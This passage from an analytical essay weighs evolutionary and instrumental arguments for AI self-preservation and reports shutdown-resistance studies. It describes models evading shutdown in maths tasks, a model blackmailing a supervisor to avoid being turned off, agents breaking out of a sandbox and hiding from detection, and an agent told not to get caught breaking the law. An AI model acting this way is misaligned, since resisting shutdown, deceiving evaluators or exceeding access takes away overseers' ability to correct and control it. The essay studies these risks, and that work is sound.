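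Long-running agents are a harder case for Boudry's argument. One reader of his essay objected that agents already pursued goals for about an hour at a time, and that this length was doubling about every seven months. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, put the doubling time since 2024 at just 89 days. METR tracks the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. This doesn't measure how long an agent runs or how stable its goals are. Still, an agent that finishes a two-day task has to keep pursuing one objective through hundreds of smaller ones, so "short-sighted" no longer describes it well, though "assigned" may still apply.

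Another reader pointed to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and into Hugging Face's systems. The reader saw functional self-preservation in how the agents moved between short-lived environments to avoid detection. But in the same comment, the reader explained these moves as protecting whatever the agents were optimising, which would make staying hidden a means to another goal.

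On that reading, the incident supports Boudry in that the agents need not have valued their own survival as an end in itself, and somebody may well have assigned their target. It counts against him in that nobody had assigned the break-in, and the agents didn't wait for instructions. Drexler's observation about loose collections of models is not reassuring here either, because the attack the reader describes went on over a weekend through a swarm of short-lived environments and did not depend on any one of them lasting.

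### What training selects for, and what open evolution might

Boudry and Drexler's argument is strongest when they describe how developers train models today. Training keeps changes to a model's weights because they raise a score, not because the system avoided deletion. It can favour a tendency to persist only if that tendency raises the score, which depends on the details of the training tasks.

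If a developer sometimes interrupts an agent during training on long tasks, and the agent can work around the interruption, finish and collect the full reward, training will strengthen whatever made it do so. That could be a habit of ignoring one type of message or something more general, and varied interruptions would favour the more general tendency. Even if the developer scores an interrupted task as neither success nor failure, the agent may still gain by evading the interruption, because only a finished task earns a reward. If interruptions never occur in training, resisting them isn't directly rewarded, although a tendency to resist could still develop alongside persistence at the task itself. Training may therefore select for persistence in one agent and not in another, even though neither faces anything like a struggle for survival. Drexler's distinction between parameters and whole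 systems doesn't settle whether training will produce such a goal, because parameters also carried the goals in Ackley and Littman's world.

Boudry concedes that natural selection in the wild could produce unified systems with their own drives and an instinct for self-preservation, after "millions of rounds of selection and reproduction". Researchers have begun to study artificial versions of these conditions. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior* (2025) describes large simulated ecologies in which neural networks evolve without an objective or reward set by the experimenters.

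Millions of rounds may be a reasonable guess for agents that start with nothing, but agents that start out capable would probably need fewer. A language-model agent can already plan and represent the possibility that somebody will shut it down. It may also pass on its system prompt. A single new sentence in that prompt, instructing the agent to make sure it stays in operation, could direct all its existing abilities towards persistence. In the earlier example, a variant with a growth factor about 4 per cent higher than its rival's went from 0.1 per cent of the population to half in about 180 periods.

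The sentence would have to arise somehow, make a real difference to what the agent does, and survive copying. If people read the prompts, it would also have to avoid being noticed and deleted. A tendency that training has spread across billions of weights would be much harder to find, but small random changes would be much less likely to produce it.

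## Self-preservation as a means to other goals

An agent that was not shaped by selection can also have a reason to resist shutdown, because it cannot pursue its goal once it stops running. This argument predicts much of the same behaviour as the evolutionary one.

### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm. His main example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. He went through the reasoning in a ten-minute talk in March 2008, and the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), has roughly these steps:

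1. An intelligent system takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal.
2. If somebody turns off or destroys the chess robot, it plays no more chess.
3. By the robot's own standard, then, letting this happen is a very bad action.
4. So the robot will try hard to prevent it, unless its designers have dealt with the problem in advance.

The same reasoning gives the robot a motive to copy itself onto other machines and to acquire resources, since both would lead to more chess being played. It should also protect its goal from changes. Omohundro imagines a book-loving agent that somebody wants to alter so that it burns books. The agent has a reason to prevent this, because after the change it would destroy the books it now values.

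Omohundro calls all of these "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. He uses the word more loosely than it is used in "persistence drive", to cover anything a goal-seeking system would have reason to do.

Omohundro uses evolution to support the first step of his argument. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles without being better off, and other people can make money out of such preferences. Competitors in a market therefore push agents towards consistency, and natural selection does the same to species. But both remove only the mistakes that a competitor is currently exploiting, whereas Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to look for all its possible weaknesses. In his account, selection makes agents better at pursuing goals, while the wish to survive follows from having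 any goal.

Ordinary chess programs do not behave like his robot. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018), a blog post from a project at Utrecht University, objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space it searches. That space contains moves and positions, but not the removal of the program's power cable. The objection is right about chess programs, and it shows that the argument needs a further premise, that the agent can represent its own shutdown and work out how that would affect its goal. A language-model agent meets this condition much more easily, since it can read a message about a planned shutdown and infer that its task will remain unfinished.

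The argument from that premise is short. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reports that his nine-year-old nephew has no trouble explaining it to friends, although some members of Omohundro's audiences stood up, red in the face, to reject it.

### Bostrom's convergence thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument more general and more cautious in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The paper begins with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final (or terminal) goal. A brilliant agent might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. If the thesis is right, nobody can predict an agent's goals from its intelligence.

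According to the instrumental convergence thesis, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, because those goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom's list consists of preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring more resources.

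Bostrom argues that if an agent's final goal extends some way into the future, and in many scenarios the agent could advance that goal if it were still around, then it has an instrumental reason to be around. He claims only that agents would care about their survival "to some degree" under a fairly wide range of conditions. He also avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and people can have good instrumental reasons to do something, such as file a tax return, without having a drive to do it.

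Bostrom contrasts artificial agents with aliens. An alien would have evolved, so it might well care about food, injury, predators and its offspring. An artificial mind need not care about any of these for its own sake. This is true of an agent designed from scratch, but an agent from a long line of copies under selection might share some of the alien's concerns.

He also doubts that a software agent would put much value on any one copy of itself, because if it can make exact duplicates, only its goal has to continue. The hospital's scheduling agent should hand over to an unrelated agent with the same goal if necessary, and it has no use for descendants that no longer share that goal. Selection, by contrast, favours a lineage that keeps going, even if its members' goals change completely.

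In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) examines the argument premise by premise. He separates the claim that self-preservation would help with a wide range of goals from the claim that agents with those goals are likely to pursue it. The second does not follow from the first if agents have several goals. Staying in operation might help the hospital's agent with the timetable but conflict with another of its goals, such as respecting the staff's wishes. To predict what the agent will do, one has to know how much weight it gives each goal.

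Thorstad's other objection concerns existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent. Arguments about this danger work only if agents would resist shutdown even when their actions would lead to catastrophe, but a catastrophe would ruin most of the goals that people are likely to give an agent. This is a good objection to a quick argument from chess robots to extinction, but a much weaker one to the claim that an agent might resist an ordinary shutdown.

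### Why shutdown is best for one reward function in five

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) replaces the vague phrase "a wide range of goals" with something that can be counted. It uses Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. The paper treats a goal as a reward function, so one can ask how many reward functions make shutdown the best choice.

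Suppose an agent can end up in any of five states and will then stay there permanently. One is shutdown, and in the other four the agent keeps operating. Each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward will go to the state with the highest reward. Each state is equally likely to be that one, so shutdown is best for one reward function in five. With 99 ways to keep operating, it would be best for one in a hundred. Nothing in the calculation gives the agent a wish to survive, but it avoids shutdown under most reward functions because shutdown is only one of several options.

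Counting gives the same result without random draws. Any five different rewards can be assigned to the five states in 120 ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in 24 of them. Turner and colleagues' main theorem compares such permutations. One set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another if swapping states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. In that case, for any reward function, at least as many of its permutations favour the larger set as favour the smaller, provided that these outcomes share no states with the agent's remaining ones. Shutdown is a state the agent cannot leave, so an agent that would do better in some other state has to avoid shutdown altogether.

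They define an agent's "power" in a state as, roughly, the reward it could achieve from there, averaged across many reward functions. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the power of the shutdown state is 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state from which the agent can choose among the four others has a power of 4/5, the average of the highest of four draws. Avoiding shutdown therefore counts as seeking power, even if the agent has no interest in controlling anybody.

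How far ahead the agent looks also matters. Suppose it can reach the four other states only through a corridor, which has its own reward, and it values a reward one step later at *γ* times its present value. Going down the corridor is then worth (1 − *γ*) times the corridor's reward plus *γ* times the best of the four, on the scale where shutdown is worth its own reward. With uniform rewards, the chance that shutdown is the better choice is

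1 − [(1 − *γ*)/2 + 4*γ*/5] = 0.5 − 0.3*γ*.

An agent that cares only about the next step (*γ* = 0) should choose shutdown half the time. At *γ* = 0.9 the figure is 23 per cent, and as *γ* approaches 1 it falls to the original 20 per cent. So the argument is weaker for short-sighted agents, as Bostrom's premise about future goals would suggest.

Turner and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game enters a single final state, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including many unrelated to the game's score.

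### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem assumes a finite number of states and an agent that can see which state it is in and maximises its average reward perfectly. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold more widely, but they caution that real tasks are often only partly observable and that trained agents are rarely optimal. They also caution that they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power.

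Even in the model, seeking power is not always the best policy. In one example, one route keeps three end states within reach, and another keeps only two of them. The first route gives more power (3/4 against 2/3), but for two-thirds of reward functions it is a detour, and the optimal agent takes the second. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) repeats the example and warns against assuming that optimal policies seek power by definition.

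An option matters only if the agent can find it. Turner and colleagues describe a branch with three end states, two of which can each be reached only by one action out of an astronomical number. An agent that explores at random will probably never find those two, so a branch with two easily reached states gives it more options in practice. In the five-state case, an agent that knows how to reach only one of the alternatives to shutdown should prefer shutdown half the time.

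Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also picks an agent's desires at random, but he uses decision theory to ask which kinds of choice they favour. He finds a bias towards preserving one's desires, as Bostrom expected, but also a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, which can favour shutdown. Suppose the result of shutdown is certain, while each of the four other options is an even gamble between two outcomes. If the rewards for all nine outcomes are drawn at random from a uniform distribution, shutdown is best about 29 per cent of the time instead of 20. This is because a gamble's expected value is an average of its outcomes, so it is very high less often than the value of a certain outcome. As the number of outcomes in each gamble grows, the figure approaches 50 per cent. Staying in operation therefore has more of an advantage when it gives the agent options to choose between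 than when it mostly brings uncertainty.

The most debatable assumption Turner and colleagues make is that every permutation of the rewards counts equally. They acknowledge that designers try to specify good reward functions rather than choosing them at random. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to bring training into the model in 2023. As Thorstad describes their version, training fixes how an agent behaves in the states it has visited, and every reward function that fits this behaviour is equally likely. Suppose the agent then reaches a new state where it could shut down. For each reward function that favours shutdown, swapping two rewards gives another that favours some state the agent can keep returning to, provided the agent is patient enough. The more such states there are, the smaller the share of reward functions that favour shutdown.

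Thorstad replies that agents generalise from their training. Somebody who has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if they have never seen one before. Likewise, an agent that has learned to honour requests to stop in many situations will probably honour them in a new one, so shutdown would no longer be one of five interchangeable states. He is surely right that agents generalise, but an agent could also generalise from training that taught it to finish its tasks whatever happens. It could then rank shutdown highest in far fewer than one case in five.

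### When somebody asks the agent to stop

Most of these models also leave out the person who wants the agent to stop. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) considers an agent that can prevent somebody from pressing its off-button, leave the button alone, or try to get it pressed. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are consistent and that it cares only about what happens afterwards, not about whether it has interfered with the button. Such an agent will reliably prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and reliably try to get the button pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen then. Designers want an agent that does neither, which is hard to get if the agent nearly always prefers one outcome to the other.

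Thorstad thinks the theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. His dog would rather eat whatever it has picked up in the street, but drops it when told to. A request to stop changes the situation, partly because it is evidence that continuing could end in disaster. Suppose an agent's plan is worth 10 if it goes well and −500 if it ends in disaster, and the agent puts the chance of disaster at 1 per cent. The plan is worth 4.9 on average and shutdown is worth 0, so the agent prefers to continue. But suppose people ask it to stop in 90 per cent of the cases that would end in disaster and in only 5 per cent of the others. After a request, the chance of disaster is about 15 per cent and the plan is worth about −68 on average, so the agent should want to shut down for purely instrumental reasons.

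This works only if the agent counts the disaster as a loss. A chess robot that learns of a danger to the people in the building has no reason to stop unless the danger also threatens its chess. Thorstad thinks anyone who expects agents to be this indifferent should say why, and he points out that an agent can be far from perfectly obedient and still care about catastrophe. But an ordinary shutdown usually gives the agent much less evidence of danger, and it gives none when a company is only closing the agent to save money.

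### Telling an instrumental motive from an evolved one

In principle, an experimenter can separate the two motives by changing what shutdown does to the goal. Let *V* be the value the agent puts on its goal, *p* the chance that somebody achieves the goal if the agent keeps running, and *q* the chance if it stops. Let *s* be the value it puts on persistence for its own sake, and *c* the cost of resisting, such as lost time. The agent resists if

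*V*(*p* − *q*) + *s* > *c*.

The value of *s* is zero if an agent values persistence only as a means to other goals, and positive if selection has made persistence a goal in itself. Suppose *V* is 100, *c* is 3 and, while the task is unfinished, *p* is 0.95.

| Situation | Value of resisting if *s* = 0 | Value of resisting if *s* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else will do the task (*q* = 0.5) | 45: resists | 50: resists |
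| The task is finished, or an equally good agent takes over (*p* = *q*) | 0: accepts | 5: resists |
| A better agent takes over (*q* = 0.99) | −4: accepts | 1: accepts |

The agents behave differently only in the middle row. Someone who interrupts an agent halfway through a job and sees it resist learns very little about its motive. In the bottom row, the agent that values persistence also accepts shutdown, because the 4 points it gains from the better successor and the 3 points it would lose by resisting together outweigh the 5 points it assigns to persistence. Its acceptance shows that *s* is small compared with the other stakes, but doesn't show that *s* is zero.

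Such a test can go wrong in several ways. Bostrom points out that even an agent with the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips might keep recounting them and checking the count, because each check would make success very slightly more certain. If resisting carries no penalty, *p* needs to exceed *q* by only a tiny amount, so the agent may still have an instrumental motive to resist after it finishes the task. An experimenter therefore has to make the penalty for resisting large enough to outweigh the value of endless checking.

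Other goals have no natural end. Omohundro describes a chess robot whose goal is to make its internal counter of games won as large as possible. The robot could stop playing chess and increase the counter directly, but it would still have to be running to do so. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar possibility, in which an agent takes control of its own reward and then has reason to preserve itself and gain power so that the rewards keep coming. Its motive for self-preservation is instrumental, but it would not disappear, because the task is never finished.

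Selection might also have produced a drive to preserve the agent's lineage, which could let an agent accept the end of one copy while a thousand others run. An agent with a purely instrumental motive might accept it too, since the other copies can do the work. To distinguish the two motives, an experimenter would have to convince the agent that every copy will stop and that an unrelated system will take over its work. Resistance would then show that the agent values some kind of persistence for its own sake, but it could have acquired that value from training or human writing rather than from selection.

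The two routes can reinforce each other. Suppose a company runs agents that value persistence only as a means to doing their tasks. Some have tasks that end, such as writing a report, and accept shutdown when they finish. Others have open-ended tasks, such as improving a website, and always have a reason to continue. If resisting shutdown sometimes works, the agents with open-ended tasks last longer and become more common, as the evasive agents did in the earlier example. The population becomes harder to shut down, although no agent in it values persistence for its own sake.

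### Shutdown tests on language models

Researchers have put language models in situations where somebody is about to shut them down. Selection for survival is an unlikely explanation of what these models do, since their developers trained them and did not breed them from earlier survivors. Three other explanations are more plausible:

- **Instrumental reasoning:** the model works out that shutdown would prevent it from reaching its goal.
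- **Imitation:** the model learned from text by and about people, who usually do not want to die. Bengio and colleagues worry about superhuman abilities in an agent with merely "ordinary human self-preservation instincts".
- **Trained task completion:** training rewarded finished tasks, so the model has a habit of carrying on through interruptions.

In the most comprehensive test that Thorstad discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the researchers told the model in a message that asking for the next problem would trigger its shutdown. They counted the model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

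Schlatter and colleagues then told the models to comply with shutdown requests. The rate of resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When they told Grok 4 to allow shutdown even if this interfered with its current task, it still resisted 67 per cent of the time. When they said that the instruction took priority over every other, the rate dropped to 2 per cent.

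The behaviour of GPT-5 and o3 looks like trained task completion. The models had a task and no reason to think that anybody wanted it left unfinished, and one sentence was enough to change their behaviour. A strong attachment to staying in operation should not disappear so easily. But instrumental reasoning would produce the same pattern, since shutdown stops a model from finishing its task and a new instruction changes its goal. Grok 4's behaviour is harder to explain, but it also depended on which instruction came first, and the model almost always complied once the priority was explicit.

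Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, had already suspected in 2025 that the instructions were ambiguous. As Thorstad reports, they added an explanation of how the model should shut itself down to the strengthened shutdown request. Resistance disappeared in the three leading models they tested. It also disappeared when they told the model that it was being shut down so that they could wipe it and replace it with a more capable system.

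The second change is more informative because it comes close to the bottom row of the table. If the models had been imitating people's fear of death, being told that they were about to be wiped should have made them more resistant, not less. An instrumental reasoner has no reason to resist a more capable replacement that can do the work, and the explanation clarifies what people want for a model that was merely confused about its instructions. The result therefore counts against imitation and against any strong terminal goal of persistence in these models, but it does not distinguish instrumental reasoning from a habit of finishing tasks. Giving the models the same explanation with a less capable replacement would help distinguish them, since an instrumental reasoner should then have some reason to resist, while a model that only needed clear instructions should still comply.

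Thorstad cautions against reading too much into the Palisade study. It was a single study of one kind of task, no model could have caused significant harm by continuing, and the resistance that persisted despite clear instructions came mostly from one model. He suggests that most of the results for the other twelve might even be evidence against widespread resistance. For o3 and GPT-5, that holds only when the instruction is included. Without it, both resisted in the great majority of runs, and the people who run agents will not always think to add it.

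A 2025 experiment by Anthropic is more dramatic and harder to interpret. Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave Claude 4, one of the company's models, access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at five o'clock. Claude 4 tried to blackmail him into cancelling the shutdown.

Trained task completion is a poor explanation of the blackmail, since it is hard to see how training on ordinary tasks would reward it. Imitation is a better one, because the emails contain a deadline, a threat and a guilty secret, and in most stories with those elements somebody uses the secret. Instrumental reasoning also fits, if the model had work that it expected the shutdown to interrupt. If a successor would do that work equally well, an instrumental reasoner would lose its motive, but a model playing a threatened character would not.

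The reason an agent resists shutdown matters most for choosing a fix. Clearer instructions may be enough for a model that misunderstood what people wanted, and an agent that protects itself only as a means to another goal may accept shutdown if it knows that the work will continue. Neither approach would reliably work on an agent that valued survival for its own sake.

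## Selection by developers and markets

Selection can act on AI agents long before they copy themselves. Developers already decide which systems to improve and which to withdraw, and customers decide which to buy. Hendrycks argues that this competition will favour agents that act against human interests. His critics reply that people who choose which agents to copy will choose obedient ones.

### Hendrycks's two premises

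Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. He argues that natural selection may come to dominate AI development, because competition weakens the measures people take to stay in control, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.

He uses "selfish" for behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will probably eat it and become the fluke's next host. That is selfish in his sense, and so, often, is an AI system that takes over a task and leaves somebody without a job. The definition covers a good deal of ordinary commercial success, and an agent can meet it without having a persistence drive. (Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao argue in a 2026 article that selfishness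 is not what makes evolving AI dangerous.)

Hendrycks supports the first premise with a story about companies that adapt agents to their own needs and set limits, such as "don't break the law". A less scrupulous company tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. That agent has a few more options than the law-abiding one, so it will tend to earn more. Managers who have gone months or years without having to correct an agent stop checking its work. They give it vaguer tasks, then access to bank accounts, then the power to hire and fire. Companies that hold back fall behind their rivals, so control passes to the agents without anyone deciding that it should.

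He also points to the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, played better, but its decisions were harder to explain. Language models then gained abilities their developers had not expected. This history shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but the claim that the systems became more selfish would need separate evidence.

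The premise also requires several competitors. Hendrycks considers it highly improbable that a single trustworthy laboratory will discover how to build human-level AI and sell it so cheaply that nobody else develops their own. In that more hopeful case, the laboratory's intentions would shape nearly every agent in the world. He allows that unprecedented global coordination could also prevent the competition that selection depends on.

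For the second premise, he has to explain why AI agents would not evolve to be kind to people, given that vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours and worker ants give up reproduction. He thinks the mechanisms biologists use to explain such behaviour could make agents cooperate with one another but would not protect humans for long. Animals benefit from returning favours only while each has something to offer the other. Animals that help their relatives are helping copies of their own genes, and an AI agent is much more closely related to other agents than to any person. Cooperative groups can beat uncooperative ones, but a group of highly capable agents might do better without human members.

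The point about favours holds only once agents no longer need people. Humans have a great deal to offer agents as long as they own the computers and decide which agents to run. Hendrycks accepts that cooperation could make sense in that period, so this part of his argument is mostly about a later stage.

His argument about persistence applies now. Suppose a company has two AI systems, one easy to switch off and the other so closely tied to daily operations that switching it off would cause chaos. When the company next cuts costs, it will probably keep the second. An agent could reach the same position by persuading the staff that an easily accessible off-switch makes it less reliable. But the company may also have created the dependence itself, without any persuasion, by gradually adding connections that were each convenient.

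### Cowen's complaint

The economist Tyler Cowen did not understand why Hendrycks found his own argument so convincing. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, he objected that Hendrycks had made a series of verbal arguments about a subject for which biologists and economists have plenty of formal models. He thought someone who put the probability of doom above 80 per cent, as Hendrycks had, ought to have a formal model.

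Cowen wants any model of AI selection to include people's tendency to copy and recommend the systems that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Some users might want a ruthless agent, but Cowen doesn't look for ruthless assistants, and few employers do.

He also wants the model to include contracts. Economists study how a principal, such as an employer, can pay an agent so that the agent gains by doing what the principal wants. If the agent doesn't mind risk, the right contract can in theory get the best possible result. If it dislikes risk, it will shirk somewhat but still do a fair amount of work. And if AI agents shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them, which would select against shirking. Such contracts work only if the agent wants something that people can withhold, and this may not be true of an agent with its own bank account.

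The complaint is fair, because companies choose agents at every stage of Hendrycks's story, but he never specifies what they choose for, how well they can measure it or how strongly they prefer it. In the earlier example of compliant and evasive agents, the outcome depended heavily on these factors.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) is a first attempt at roughly this kind of model, for AI systems that help design their successors. The model has two main parts. The fitness function, which people control, determines how much computing power each program receives. The transition kernel gives the probability that a program of one kind will produce a successor of another kind, and it depends on the programs themselves.

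A small example with invented numbers shows why both parts matter. Suppose people prefer cautious programs to reckless ones, so they give cautious programs enough computing power to grow by 10 per cent per period and reckless programs only enough to keep their numbers level. If 5 per cent of each kind's successors turn out to be of the other kind, the population settles at about 68 per cent cautious. But if cautious programs find it hard to design cautious successors, and 20 per cent of theirs turn out reckless, the cautious share settles at about 26 per cent, even though people's preference is unchanged.

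Cowen is right that a model has to include what people want, but their wishes don't determine the outcome if the programs do the designing.

### More and less Darwinian

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich give a more thorough reply. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that much follows from this. The conditions are a minimum, and populations can meet them in very different ways.

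Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space offers a way to compare populations. Each dimension of the space is a way in which evolution can be more or less typical. One dimension is how faithfully features pass from parent to offspring. Another is how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. A third is the smoothness of the fitness landscape, meaning whether small changes usually make small differences to success. The clearest cases of Darwinian evolution lie close together in this space. Empires lie further out because they grow and shrink without definite offspring. Most computer viruses also lie further out because they copy themselves but don't vary.

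According to Boudry and Friederich, AI systems are also some way from the clear cases of natural selection. Developers borrow ideas from rival companies, so lines of descent merge instead of branching. New systems can differ greatly from old ones. Most importantly, intelligent people both design new variants and choose among them. Boudry and Friederich think the choosing matters more, because even random variants will evolve towards whatever an intelligent selector wants.

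A harmful trait can spread faster when lineages mix, so their argument that mixing weakens selection is less strong than it looks. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* gives the example of bacteria that become resistant to antibiotics by copying genes from quite different lineages, without waiting for the right mutation. Similarly, if one company's agents preserve their work through interruptions, and a dozen rivals copy the code that does this, the trait spreads to a dozen lineages at once.

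### Dogs, cats and chatbots

Boudry and Friederich compare the selection of AI systems mainly to domestication, which they define by who controls reproduction. Farmers decide which cows have calves, but most house cats choose their own mates, so biologists often regard cats as only partly domesticated. An animal population goes feral when it regains control of its own breeding. By this standard, AI systems are thoroughly domesticated, because developers decide which ones to build, release and discontinue, and models such as GPT-4 do not produce their own successors.

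They accuse Hendrycks of relying on two meanings of "natural selection". He counts any process that meets Lewontin's conditions when he argues that natural selection will act on AI, but his evidence that it produces selfishness comes from blind selection, in which nobody chooses. Dog breeding also met Lewontin's conditions. Breeders of many kinds of dog killed aggressive animals or kept them from breeding, and the dogs became meek and obedient, which is the opposite of what Hendrycks predicts.

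Hendrycks explains in an appendix that he ignores the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that populations evolve under both, but argue that the kind of selection greatly affects what they evolve into. They are clearly right about this, because a company that controls copying and removal can set the growth factor of evasive agents at any level, provided it can recognise evasion.

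Boudry and Friederich note that controlling an animal's reproduction does not make it safe. People bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how efficiently they kill. The result depends on what the breeder wants. For most commercial AI, they expect selection to favor docility, and they quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who thinks that systems "with even a slight edge in serving us better" will multiply.

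They also think that competition between breeders matters little. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid dangerous airlines and regulators punish them. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, the exposure of security failures and the resulting legal settlements helped bankrupt the company. Nuclear power has also become safer, although some early critics predicted that competition would erode its standards.

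The comparison with airlines leaves out who gets hurt. Airline passengers care about safety because they are on the plane. Hendrycks's agent, which has instructions not to get caught, harms other people while doing what its owner wants, so the owner may be happy with it. Selection by owners would favour this agent unless courts or regulators penalised the owner. Boudry and Friederich do include regulation and liability laws among the pressures that make technologies safer, but if those are needed, docility towards the customer isn't enough to make agents safe.

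Boudry and Friederich consider two other differences between AI and aircraft or reactors. The first is that engineers can list the main ways a reactor might fail, such as losing its coolant, whereas a general AI system could cause harm in countless ways. They answer that wide use will also bring wide testing, so people will select against many different faults. The second is that AI systems are opaque even to their makers. They reply that plants and animals were also opaque to breeders for most of the history of breeding. Potato breeders did not know how heredity worked at the molecular level, and some of their new varieties turned out to be poisonous.

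The potato example shows, as intended, that breeders can select without understanding. It also shows that they can produce a trait they never wanted and discover it only after someone eats the potato. Selecting agents for good work could introduce a drive to persist in the same way, if the two traits occur together.

### Can selection hide its own results?

One objection is that an intelligent agent might realise what people are selecting for and pretend to have it. Boudry and Friederich reply that an agent would hide selfish aims only if it already had them, so the objection assumes what it is supposed to explain. They add that the deception would count as Darwinian only if it built up over many generations, each a little more selfish than the last, while designers failed at every stage to respond effectively. They know of no good reason to expect this.

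Ofria's digital organisms are a counterexample to the first part of this reply. They had no aims to hide but evolved to look like slow copiers during his test. Selection can therefore produce concealment in a population that starts without selfishness, if the selector relies on a test that differs from normal life.

The second part of the reply is more convincing, since Ofria did eventually solve the problem. But he could measure copying rates directly in the main population. A company that can't measure its agents' motives directly may not find out that its test has failed.

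Boudry and Friederich also consider AI systems taking over the design of their successors. They expect this to be even less blind than human breeding, since a highly intelligent system would plan its own development. That may be true, but the breeder would then be an AI system instead of a person. Dogs became docile because docility benefited their breeders. An AI system that selects its successors with great foresight would not necessarily select them for obedience to people. This possibility is less remote than the example of GPT-4 suggests, since *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* describes AI systems as already playing "a substantial and increasing role" in designing the next generation.

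### What breeders select for and what they can see

Müller and colleagues agree that catastrophe is less likely while humans act as breeders, but they do not think breeding is safe. One reason is that people breed AI systems for cognitive ability, which few cattle breeders wanted. In their July 2026 reply to Boudry, they describe a trade-off between how useful such systems are and how easily people can control them. If they are right, a breeder who keeps selecting for ability will gradually lose control, even without meaning to make the systems less controllable.

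In "Crystal Nights", Daniel wants minds that are both brilliant and devoted, and Julie suspects that the two traits conflict. Whether they do in a real population depends on how they vary together, which has to be measured before the equation for correlated traits can be applied. The correlation could be positive or negative, because a more capable agent can find more ways round a restriction, but a less capable one may fail to understand it. In Palisade's shutdown tests, the three most capable models resisted most often, yet two of them almost always complied once the researchers told them to. These results don't fit a simple trade-off, though they come from training rather than breeding.

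Müller and colleagues' other reason is that breeders of complex AI systems can judge them only by their behavior. Biologists would call this a "phenotypic" evaluation, because it looks at the organism and not at its genes. It can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure.

Suppose one variant of an agent fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks, and another once in a million. A company tests each variant on 10,000 tasks. The first has about a 90 per cent chance of passing without a failure and the second about 99 per cent, so the test will usually find no difference between them. Over ten million tasks in use, however, the company can expect about a hundred disasters if it chose the first variant and ten if it chose the second. A company that can't tell which variant is safer can't select for safety, and it could easily choose the more dangerous one because it is slightly faster.

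Boudry answers that breeders have always judged by observable traits. For thousands of years, people bred the dogs they wanted without knowing anything about genes. He admits that this approach is "not without risk" but doesn't think it makes AI any less domesticated.

This is correct about the word "domesticated", but dogs are a poor guide to the size of the risk, which depends on how many copies share a flaw. Dogs all differ a little, and one that suddenly attacks a stranger can injure only the people nearby. A company may run a million identical instances of one agent, all with the same hidden flaw, and they could all meet the situation that triggers it on the same day.

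The breeder could face this problem before AI reaches human-level intelligence. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes Müller and colleagues, who call human-level AI an arbitrary threshold. They think the point at which AI systems become complex enough to evolve further complexity may matter more.

### A market for arithmetic

Until recently, both sides had to argue mostly from the examples of dogs, potatoes and computer viruses. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) put language-model agents under selection and measured the results.

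Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. In each round, every agent had to multiply the same two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended reasoning switched off. They differed only in their system prompts, which were variations on a plain instruction to answer arithmetic questions and submit a number.

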